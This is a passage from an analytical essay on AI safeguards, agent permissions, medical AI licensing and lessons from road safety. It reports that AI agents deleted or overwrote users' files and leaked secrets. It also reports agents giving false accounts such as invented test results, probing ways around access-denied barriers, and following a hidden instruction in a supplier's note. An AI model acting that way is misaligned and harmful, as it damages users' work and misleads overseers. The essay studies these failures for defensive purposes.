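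A refusal rate of 0.05% would still produce 500,000 refusals per billion requests. If only 1,000 of the billion were malicious, at least 99.8% of the refusals would go to innocent people, even if the system caught every attacker. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of malicious requests, and it surely differs by subject.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If the system sends flagged questions to a slightly weaker model, a thousand false alarms for each real one may be acceptable to stop a weapon. The same ratio would be intolerable if each flag closed an account or went to the police.

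The 99% in the illustration is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one got through. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred flagged requests from one account are easy to notice. Repeated attempts are another reason to look beyond single requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These safeguards can hinder people who look suspicious for innocent reasons, such as a security researcher who studies attacks. Vetting can help them, but it always reduces their privacy.

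### Limits on what an agent can do

Designers don't have to control the requests an AI agent receives if they can control its actions. An agent acts through tools that a developer connects to it, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that edits files. If it has no way to make a payment, it can't buy anything, whatever the user types. Restricting the tools is the nearest equivalent to giving a lift only a few buttons. It prevents both careless mistakes and misuse, as long as each tool does only a few things.

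Many agents can also use the command line, which lets them run any program on the computer. If a developer blocks deletion in the file editor, the agent may still delete the file with a command. Filters on commands have the same weakness as filters on requests, because many different commands can have the same effect and a harmless-looking one can start a destructive program.

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, confines the agent to part of the computer. It addresses mistakes of scope, such as tidying the wrong folder, and limits the damage if the agent follows hidden instructions in a web page. But it does not protect the files inside the workspace, which are often the ones the user cares about. It also blocks legitimate work that needs access to something outside it. Many products then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and users who see that offer often enough may turn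 the sandbox off.

Spending limits guard against purchases the user didn't want, whether the agent misunderstood or somebody tricked it. A cap enforced by the bank or payment service would hold even if the model failed to follow its instructions. It would not stop a small unwanted purchase, or several of them if the cap applied to each payment separately.

OpenAI has tested a softer measure, giving the model a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The tests used deliberately confusing office tasks. The table shows the share of tests that ended badly with and without the policy.

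| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal and the newer one only a little. Even with it, Astra made unauthorised transactions in about one test in 23, so a fixed cap would still be worth having. (Whether people read such requests for approval before agreeing to them is a separate question.)

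An instruction is a weaker safeguard than an interlock, even when a model is well trained to follow it. In another OpenAI test, models met a barrier such as an access-denied message, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards. For vetted customers whose agents take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI recommends checking each action against the approved scope, keeping separate limits on files and networks, and blocking the action if the check is unavailable.

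Somebody also has to choose the limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, but it would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own limits and found that none fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that works the same way every time. The five commercial agents they tried mostly offered a choice between frequent interruptions and an AI reviewer that users could not inspect and could adjust only a little.

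### Agents that damaged their users' files

Reversible actions are the last of these safeguards. They help with mistakes that nobody noticed in time, which no list of forbidden actions can fully anticipate. The best evidence on why they matter comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, who studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent do everything without asking.)

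The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly concern agents that write software, such as Claude Code and Codex. In 158 of them a user had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. Zhong and colleagues examined the effects in the first two groups, leaving out reports that didn't give the relevant detail:

- Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%.
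- In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project that the agent was working on.
- In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.
- In 40%, the user could not recover everything. Another 29% could, but only with substantial effort.

One AI agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Another tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

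Many of the 290 reports had more than one cause. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports, weaknesses in the surrounding software that is supposed to contain those errors contributed to 218, and problems with users' approval of actions contributed to 105. Telling the agent to be careful did not reliably prevent problems. In 56 reports, it failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory during a long session.

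These figures don't measure how often agents damage files, since people don't post reports when nothing goes wrong. They do weaken the idea that training users would solve the problem, because most people who use coding agents can presumably program. People who can't program are probably less likely to have a backup.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that makes an agent's changes visible and reversible. The agent works as usual, but its changes go into a holding area instead of the real files. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system pauses before the agent opens a sensitive file and asks the user about that file by name, which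 is easier to judge than a line of computer code.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a formatting program also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, the damage went ahead in ten of the tasks, and in the other the agent became suspicious and asked first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage in the other three as a normal part of the job, but the original files remained safe until the user approved the changes. On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate.

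This is an impressive result for a safeguard that works without access to the user's request. But the designers ran the test themselves, the projects were tiny, and no human reviewed the three cases the agent let through. A user who sees that a program has deleted a folder may well treat the deletion as intended, as the agent did.

### How far limits on consequences can go

Safeguards that limit consequences, like those on lifts and defibrillators, need something measurable. Lost files, money spent and the force of a robot's arm can all be measured, and engineers have decades of mathematics for keeping machines within physical limits, such as a maximum force.

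Other consequences are harder to specify. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) discuss household robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A robot can obey every limit on speed and force while serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense rules of this kind. There may therefore be no complete list of bad consequences, just as there is no complete list of possible requests.

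Individually harmless steps can also combine to produce a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then prepares to send. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send files, so a check on the sending step alone finds nothing wrong.

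Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources went into each file and compares the final result with the user's original restriction. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of harmful results for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though it interfered slightly with legitimate work. This is good evidence for the reply, but the monitor works only if the user thought to state the restriction.

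The reply is weakest for ordinary chatbots, whose only action is to produce text. A sandbox or spending limit can't protect a woman on warfarin from a wrong answer about ibuprofen, because the harm happens when she swallows the pill. The chatbot's provider can control only the answer, so it still has to judge what she asked and what she left out.

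## Two other answers: a professional in between, or open use and stronger defences

If a chatbot gives the woman on warfarin a wrong answer about ibuprofen, the pharmacist might still catch the mistake when she collects the tablets. Some people would make a check like that compulsory by keeping a licensed professional between the public and AI in medicine, therapy and law. Others would leave AI open to everyone and strengthen protection where harm could happen, such as at a pharmacy counter, in a bank payment or on an out-of-date computer.

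### What a professional adds

Doctors, therapists and lawyers owe their clients a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them. This duty often means doing something the client didn't ask for. A therapist whose client mentions suicide in passing has to follow it up. Chatbots often do the same, but they have no professional licence that they could lose for failing to do so.

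A professional can also examine the patient. Drug Topics gives the example of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, through an AI service. A pharmacist can take the patient's blood pressure, which the AI can't do. The patient could buy a cuff and type in the reading, but patients can only report what they know how to measure and think is worth mentioning.

Professionals can also lose the right to practise. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had missed the error, so professional checking can fail. But the judge knew whom to fine, and every other lawyer who heard about it had a reason to check the cases they cite.

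American law already reserves much of this work for licensed professionals. Under state and federal laws, only they may prescribe, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, and states have similar rules for practising law. In 2025 several states extended the principle to AI. Nevada barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further and banned therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Illinois therapists may still use AI for notes and scheduling, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as part of their therapy. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

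The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000.

These rules work best against products that call themselves therapists or lawyers. It is much less clear that a ban on AI therapy covers a general-purpose chatbot's reply to someone who describes a panic attack. A strict rule may therefore remove the specialised products, which a regulator could inspect, and leave people with the general ones.

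### Utah's acne pilot

Utah, by contrast, is testing how far the professional's role can be reduced. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot there in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult in Utah pays $4.99 a month, proves their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

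The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients who need anything else go to Nolla's clinicians (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The list probably does more for safety than any other part of the design. For example, it rules out isotretinoin capsules, which work well against severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Utah has in effect given a prescribing system the single purpose and few options that made lifts and defibrillators manageable.

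Doctors withdraw in stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, doctors check only a sample. Bruce describes weekly samples, while Nolla, quoted by ABC News, says doctors review 10% of each month's prescriptions and every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To reach each new stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

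Those targets allow a lot of uncertainty. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be good enough for a skin cream whose effects doctors already know well, but it would not be good enough for a blood thinner.

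The final stage also protects future patients better than current ones. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are wrong. A 10% sample will contain one of the 10 on average, with about a one-in-three chance of containing none. Even when a reviewer finds a mistake, the patient may have been using the wrong cream for weeks.

Utah had already started two pilots in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* covers one run by Doctronic, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* covers one run by Legion Health.

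| Company | What its AI may do | Clinician approves each case first | Clinician reviews each case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | Until the system has proved safe | Random sample of about 10% |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Sampling, and audits after incidents |
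| Nolla Health | Issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | 10% sample, and every side effect or referral |

Legion needs more than 98% agreement to leave its first stage and 99% to leave its second. These targets are much stricter than Nolla's, which makes sense if the wrong psychiatric drug does more damage than the wrong cream.

Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. Officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and they reminded the members that their role was advisory.

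Smith worried mainly that a patient's condition can change between prescriptions. The list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Doctronic's AI must ask about new side effects and check for interactions, so it does more than a chatbot that only answers questions, but a patient can't report an undiagnosed ulcer. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, replied that the system had mostly been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial cases to doctors. The state did remove several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Boyd told KSL that members of the licensing board helped plan the acne pilot.

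### Whether Utah has licensed a machine

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla "regulatory mitigation only". The state relaxes specified rules for one product for 12 months and does not endorse it. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, and it may not sell patients' data. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the profession must also sign any such agreement.

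Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the label makes little difference. He told Perrone, when discussing the Doctronic pilot, that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license".

An ordinary competence licence requires proof of skill first, but Utah gives permission first and gets much of the proof later, from the treatment of paying patients. Nolla did test its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Bressman argued that the state should have demanded data on renewals before Doctronic launched, instead of taking the company's word. The closest comparison is probably a learner driver's permit, which allows supervised practice on real roads, although here the learner is software and the permit belongs to the company that sells it.

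### Proposals to license medical AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) suggest licensing medical AI much as states license doctors and nurses. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, an AI system would first pass "national board examinations" and then serve a supervised "residency" in approved hospitals. Its licence would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. A board could put the system on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and would publish the names of disciplined models.

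Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a more specific version in April 2026, aimed at AI that works without supervision. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. Human clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. If it did well, it would get a licence for that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone. The licence would last one or two years. A new federal office would run the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it.

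An examination designed for people may not work as well for AI systems. Examiners need to ask a doctor only a few hundred questions, because someone who gets the hard ones right can nearly always do the easy things too. AI systems have often failed at things that no doctor would get wrong, so a high score is weaker evidence that they can do untested work. The supervised period helps with this. Bressman and colleagues would also repeat the tests every year, though the developer may replace the model between tests.

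Revoking the licence would be unusually effective, at least for a hosted model, because it could remove the AI from every clinic the same day. A hospital that dismisses a bad doctor protects only its own patients. But revocation would also leave clinics that had come to depend on the AI with no one to do its work.

Some supporters of licensing AI mainly want to get it into use faster. One is the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), which lawmakers in several states have drawn on, would require a supermajority of regulators to pass any rule that restricts what medical AI may do. The institute presents this as protection against "professional turf wars". Doctors do have incomes to protect but, like the steamboat engineers who fought the safety guard, they may also be partly right. A supermajority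 rule would make it harder to respond to evidence of harm, whoever brought it.

### When there is no professional to see

A rule that every patient must see a professional doesn't help a patient who can't get or afford an appointment. Most counties in Utah have a shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Bergman argues that AI which only helps existing clinicians can't close such gaps, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients can get care. Only systems that handle some cases alone would add capacity.

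Defenders of the professions can answer that bad care is little better than none, especially if it persuades someone to stop looking for a doctor. Cheap AI could also become the permanent service for poor and rural patients while richer ones continue to see people. Defenders can add that the range of reserved work could be narrowed. Pharmacists could take on more of it, and a doctor could be on call instead of approving each case. Nolla's patients can already message a doctor at any time without paying extra.

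For mild acne the access argument seems to win. The treatments are well understood, the list is short, and Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, makes the reasonable point that dermatologists who see fewer spots have more time for melanoma. The argument is less convincing for therapy, even though the shortage there is worse, because nobody can draw up a short list of permitted things to say to a person in despair. An on-call doctor also helps only patients who realise that something is wrong. (Studies of real patients are the best way to find out how often they do.)

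Fadul would like to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen are unsafe for some women with high blood pressure, so the AI would need a blood pressure reading, which a face scan can't provide.

### Open use, with protection at the point of harm

People who hold the other position doubt that anyone can control a general-purpose tool by controlling who has it. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares AI models to computers and pens, since nobody can guarantee that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. Howard argues that the only way to stop people misusing a powerful model is to keep the model itself from them and offer a restricted service instead. But then the few with full access, such as the company's staff and anyone who bribes them or steals a copy, have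 far more power than everyone else. Howard thinks that difference in power would be more dangerous than the misuse the restriction was meant to prevent.

Howard would therefore regulate how people use AI, but not its development. Companies that connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need a safety audit first. Governments would also secure physical resources that an attacker would need, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA.

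This works because most crimes need more than information. A hacker with AI-written code still needs a computer whose owner hasn't installed the latest security update. Someone planning to make a virus may have to order DNA, and the supplier can compare the order with the genomes of known pathogens and check the customer. A fraudster with a perfectly written message still needs a bank to release the money, and British banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days. These defences don't depend on guessing what a chatbot's user intends, and they work whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

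The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about fraudulent emails in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal its purpose, they would rely mainly on the filters in email services and browsers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) broadened this argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect advanced AI to be transformative but think that people and organisations will adapt to it more slowly than its abilities grow. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is only one of the many kinds of defence they favour. They call resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover from it, "the most neglected component". Resilience covers accidents as well as attacks. For example, a hospital with good backups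 can restore its records whether a criminal deleted them or an AI agent did so by mistake.

The pharmacist's check at the counter also fits this position, because it doesn't require anyone to supervise the woman's conversation with her chatbot. The check fails if she takes ibuprofen she already has at home.

### Licensing developers is a different question

Most of what advocates of openness wrote about licensing AI in 2023 and 2024 was about licensing the companies that build models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models.

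Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that such a rule would soon be unenforceable. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, took 384 specialised chips two months, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most, while leaving a handful of companies in control. If thousands of products then relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all.

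Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the US communications regulator, draws on the agency's experience of enforcing licences. The agency oversaw more than three million radio licences, yet one pirate station it shut down was just a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The former chairman also found that licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them. The essay instead proposes a dedicated regulator to set standards for the effects of all AI products, from large and small companies.

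Only some of these objections apply to licensing users.

| Objection | Licensing developers | Licensing users |
|---|---|---|
| People can get round it | They can train a model in secret, more cheaply each year | They can download an open-weight model or borrow an account |
| There are too many people to check | Few companies are at the frontier, though the number could grow | Hundreds of millions from the first day |
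| It concentrates power | Few companies may build strong models | Whoever runs the checks decides who may use strong models |
| Everyone depends on the same few models | Likely to get worse | Little direct effect |
| It invades privacy | Mostly affects companies and data centres | Affects everyone who has to prove who they are |

Someone could consistently support one kind of licence and reject the other. Howard's worry about unequal power seems to apply at least as strongly to vetting users, since trusted-access programmes deliberately give some people more capable models than others. But falling training costs do little to weaken checks on users of a hosted model, because its provider can refuse them access.

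### Harms that outrun the defences

The white paper that Howard was answering, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had considered protecting one sector at a time and concluded that this would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. Howard called that an assumption, and the paper did little to defend it, but one can argue for it from how defences have worked in practice.

Organisations don't always install the defences available to them. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the update. If AI lets attackers turn a newly published fix into a working attack within hours, even well-run organisations may install the fix too late.

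Infectious disease is harder still to defend against, because it spreads from person to person. Suppose an engineered virus starts with one case and the number of new cases doubles every four days. After 100 days and 25 doublings, there would be more than 33 million new cases every four days. An international coalition aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about three times as long. Distancing and masks would slow the spread, so the real numbers should be lower. Even so, a defence that begins after release starts far behind the outbreak, and preventing release depends on every DNA supplier making the checks.

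Howard expected AI to help defenders find the weak points first, arguing that AI can't use a piece of infrastructure to cause harm without identifying it. That may be true, but finding a weak point doesn't fix it, and an attacker needs only one that is still open. Howard conceded that securing every DNA printer would be "a big job", but insisted that it was a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at under 1%, which is very hard to defend in 2026.

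Howard's assumption that a model can do no harm during development is also no longer safe. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer was involved.

For fraud and most accidents, open use with better defences still looks right, because each loss is limited and banks, hospitals and software companies can learn from it. There may be no chance to learn from a pandemic. Restricting the few abilities that could start one would give laboratories and DNA suppliers time to put their checks in place, even if the restriction lasted only the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan thought a licence might provide.

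## Whether licences or safer machines prevent more accidents

People who want a licence for AI users often point to cars. Briefly's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* summarises a Psychology Today essay of the same name, which recalls that 49,000 Americans died in car accidents in 1966, the year the United States adopted compulsory vehicle safety standards. The essay concludes that "the solution wasn't to ban cars; it was to require driver's licenses". It argues that a digital licence would do the same for AI by making people learn critical thinking and the basics of how AI works.

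Road traffic is a sensible source of evidence, since drivers are ordinary members of the public and most have passed a test. But the essay has the history wrong. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driving licences in 1903, according to the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), though Missouri didn't examine anyone until 1952. FHWA's *Highway Statistics 2004* shows that every state required a licence by 1954 and an examination first by 1959, so the whole country already licensed drivers and tested new ones when the deaths of 1966 happened.

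Federal regulation of the car was new in 1966. Olmstead, in *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, quotes the law's stated purpose, which includes the "establishment of safety standards for motor vehicles". The bill passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 371 to 0, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Congress also addressed drivers. On the same day, President Johnson signed the Highway Safety Act, which pushed states to improve driver education and licensing as well as roads.

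### What driving lessons achieve

The best-known experiment on driver education took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, around 1980. Researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 secondary-school students to three groups. One took a long course with classroom teaching, simulators and practice on the road, another took a short course that covered little more than the licensing test, and the third had no driving course at school. Students from the long course who got a licence had slightly fewer crashes at first, but the advantage soon faded. Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) later counted everyone in each group, licensed or not, and found that students assigned to the long course, which had helped them start driving sooner, had more crashes than those with no course.

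Roberts and Kwan (2001) reviewed three randomised trials of school driving courses, including DeKalb, and concluded that the courses led to earlier licences. They found no evidence that the courses reduced crashes. Lessons for licensed drivers do little better. Ker and colleagues (2005) pooled randomised trials covering more than 300,000 of these drivers and found 2% fewer crashes among those who received extra education, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% fewer to 1% more.

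Some newer evidence suggests that driving courses reduce crashes. Shell, Newman and colleagues (2015) followed more than 150,000 teenagers in Nebraska, where new drivers could either take a course or log hours of supervised practice. About 11% of those who took the course crashed within two years, compared with 13% of those who logged practice hours. But the teenagers or their parents chose between the two, and families who pay for a course may be more careful in other ways.

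The content of a driving test may matter more than the length of the lessons. In 2002 Britain added a hazard perception test, in which candidates watch film of a road and respond when they see danger developing. Wells and colleagues (2008) found that new drivers who had taken it had about 11% fewer accidents of the type it was meant to prevent. This was not a randomised trial either, but the result is plausible, because noticing danger early is a skill the rest of the test doesn't require. An AI course would probably need to train something equally specific, such as noticing when a confident answer has left out a number, rather than the essay's much vaguer "critical thinking".

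### Limits on new drivers

Under graduated licensing, a new driver first practises with an adult in the car, then drives alone under restrictions, typically a ban on driving late at night and a limit on teenage passengers. The driver gets a full licence after keeping to the rules for a set period.

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. The studies compared crash rates before and after a licensing scheme began, or between places with and without one. Crash rates fell everywhere. Among 16-year-olds, they fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range from 8% to 27% across five studies. The rate of crashes that injured someone fell by a median of 21%, with a range from 2% to 46%. The studies did not assign teenagers to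 the schemes at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Russell and colleagues adjusted for such changes by comparing the teenagers with other groups in the same places.

These figures are crashes per 16-year-old in the population, including those who don't drive. If a new rule halved the amount that 16-year-olds drove and changed nothing else, their crashes per person would fall by about half without anyone having become a better driver. Reducing driving in this way is a real gain in safety and the main reason limits can succeed where lessons fail. A lesson has to change what a teenager does months later with no instructor in the car, while a passenger limit works whenever friends stay at home. Chen and colleagues (2000) found that a 16-year-old driver's risk of dying on a trip was nearly three times as high with three or more passengers as with none, so a rule that removes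 those trips removes some of the most dangerous ones.

Lessons can also increase the risk of accidents by making students more confident and leading them to drive more. Students who took the long course in DeKalb County, for example, started driving earlier. A graduated licence keeps new drivers off the most dangerous roads while they gain experience on safer ones.

Graduated licensing may only postpone some of the learning. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared US states over two decades and found that stronger schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. This may be because some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and then started with less practice. Russell and colleagues could not tell which restriction did the most good, although schemes with more restrictions seemed to prevent more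 deaths.

The risk of losing a licence can also influence drivers long after they pass the test. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007) studied drink-driving laws in 46 states. Where officials could suspend a licence immediately after a failed breath test, alcohol-related fatal crashes fell by about 5%. Suspending licences only after a conviction had no clear effect. The speed of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as its severity. This is encouraging for AI providers, who can suspend an account within minutes, although its user can then open another.

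### How the lives-saved figures work

By comparison, the estimates for safer vehicles look very large. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that improvements to cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

Lives saved can't be counted directly, so Kahane estimated them from records of fatal crashes. NHTSA had already estimated how much each device cut the risk of death, mostly by comparing vehicles built just before and just after a model received it. Kahane noted which devices the vehicle in each fatal crash had, then used these estimates to calculate how many more people would have died in such crashes without them.

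The report gives an example that starts with 1,000 drivers who would die in head-on collisions with other vehicles if their cars were built to 1960 standards. An energy-absorbing steering column cuts the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut that by 25.3%, to 381. Together, the three devices save 619 lives. The number of lives credited to each device depends on the order of the calculation, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes that each device cuts deaths by the same percentage whatever else is in the car.

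| Device | Cut in deaths | Lives credited, oldest device first | Lives credited, newest device first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 121 | 52 |
| Three-point belt | 42% | 369 | 314 |
| Air bag | 25.3% | 129 | 253 |
| All three | 61.9% | 619 | 619 |

The number of lives credited to the steering column falls by more than half when it is counted last, because many of the same people have already been counted as saved by seat belts and air bags.

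The method also assumes that people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that they drive less carefully, which cancels the benefit and endangers pedestrians. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested this with data on belt use in every US state and found no clear sign of more reckless driving. But they also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA's figures implied, so the total may well be too high. According to Jensen, a reporter for FairWarning, NHTSA has conceded that "no database" holds enough information to produce exact counts.

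Regulation also accounts for only part of the improvement in vehicle safety. NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), one of the studies it announces, attributes only 64% of those lives saved, or 552,174, to the standards. The rest were saved by equipment that manufacturers had fitted voluntarily. Some of their reasons were commercial. IIHS's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that improvements made in response to its crash-test ratings saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, although no law required a good rating.

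Engineers can also be wrong about what will save lives. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, reduced crashes but not deaths. This is a good reason to measure AI safeguards by the harm that reaches people, not only by the number of bad answers they block.

### The seat belt needs a driver who wears it

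Seat belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved by vehicle safety technology since 1960, more than half, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. A belt is not foolproof, because it protects only people who wear it. American cars had belts for years before most people wore them. Simons and colleagues report that belt use rose from below 15% in 1983 to above 80% by 2007.

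In Kahane's yearly figures, the number of lives saved by vehicle technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, the steepest rise in the series. This happened because states began to fine people for not buckling up, and millions of them started using the seat belts already in their cars. The calculation attributes all of this to vehicle technology, although the gain depended on laws about behaviour.

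Safety devices that depend on the user's cooperation tend to miss the people who need them most. In 2024, about 91% of front-seat occupants wore a seat belt, according to the National Safety Council, but about 40% of those who died in daytime crashes that year did not, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025*. The unbelted died at roughly seven times the rate of the belted. Belts cut the risk of death in the front seat by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks, which accounts for a difference of about two to two and a half times. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who the unbelted are and how they or their drivers behave. A permission prompt that a careless user can switch off has the same weakness.

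Air bags and stronger door locks ask much less of the driver, and in that respect are closer to a lift's interlock.

### Dentists and midwives

Economists who study licensed occupations can measure a licence's effect on prices separately from its effect on safety, which isn't possible with road statistics.

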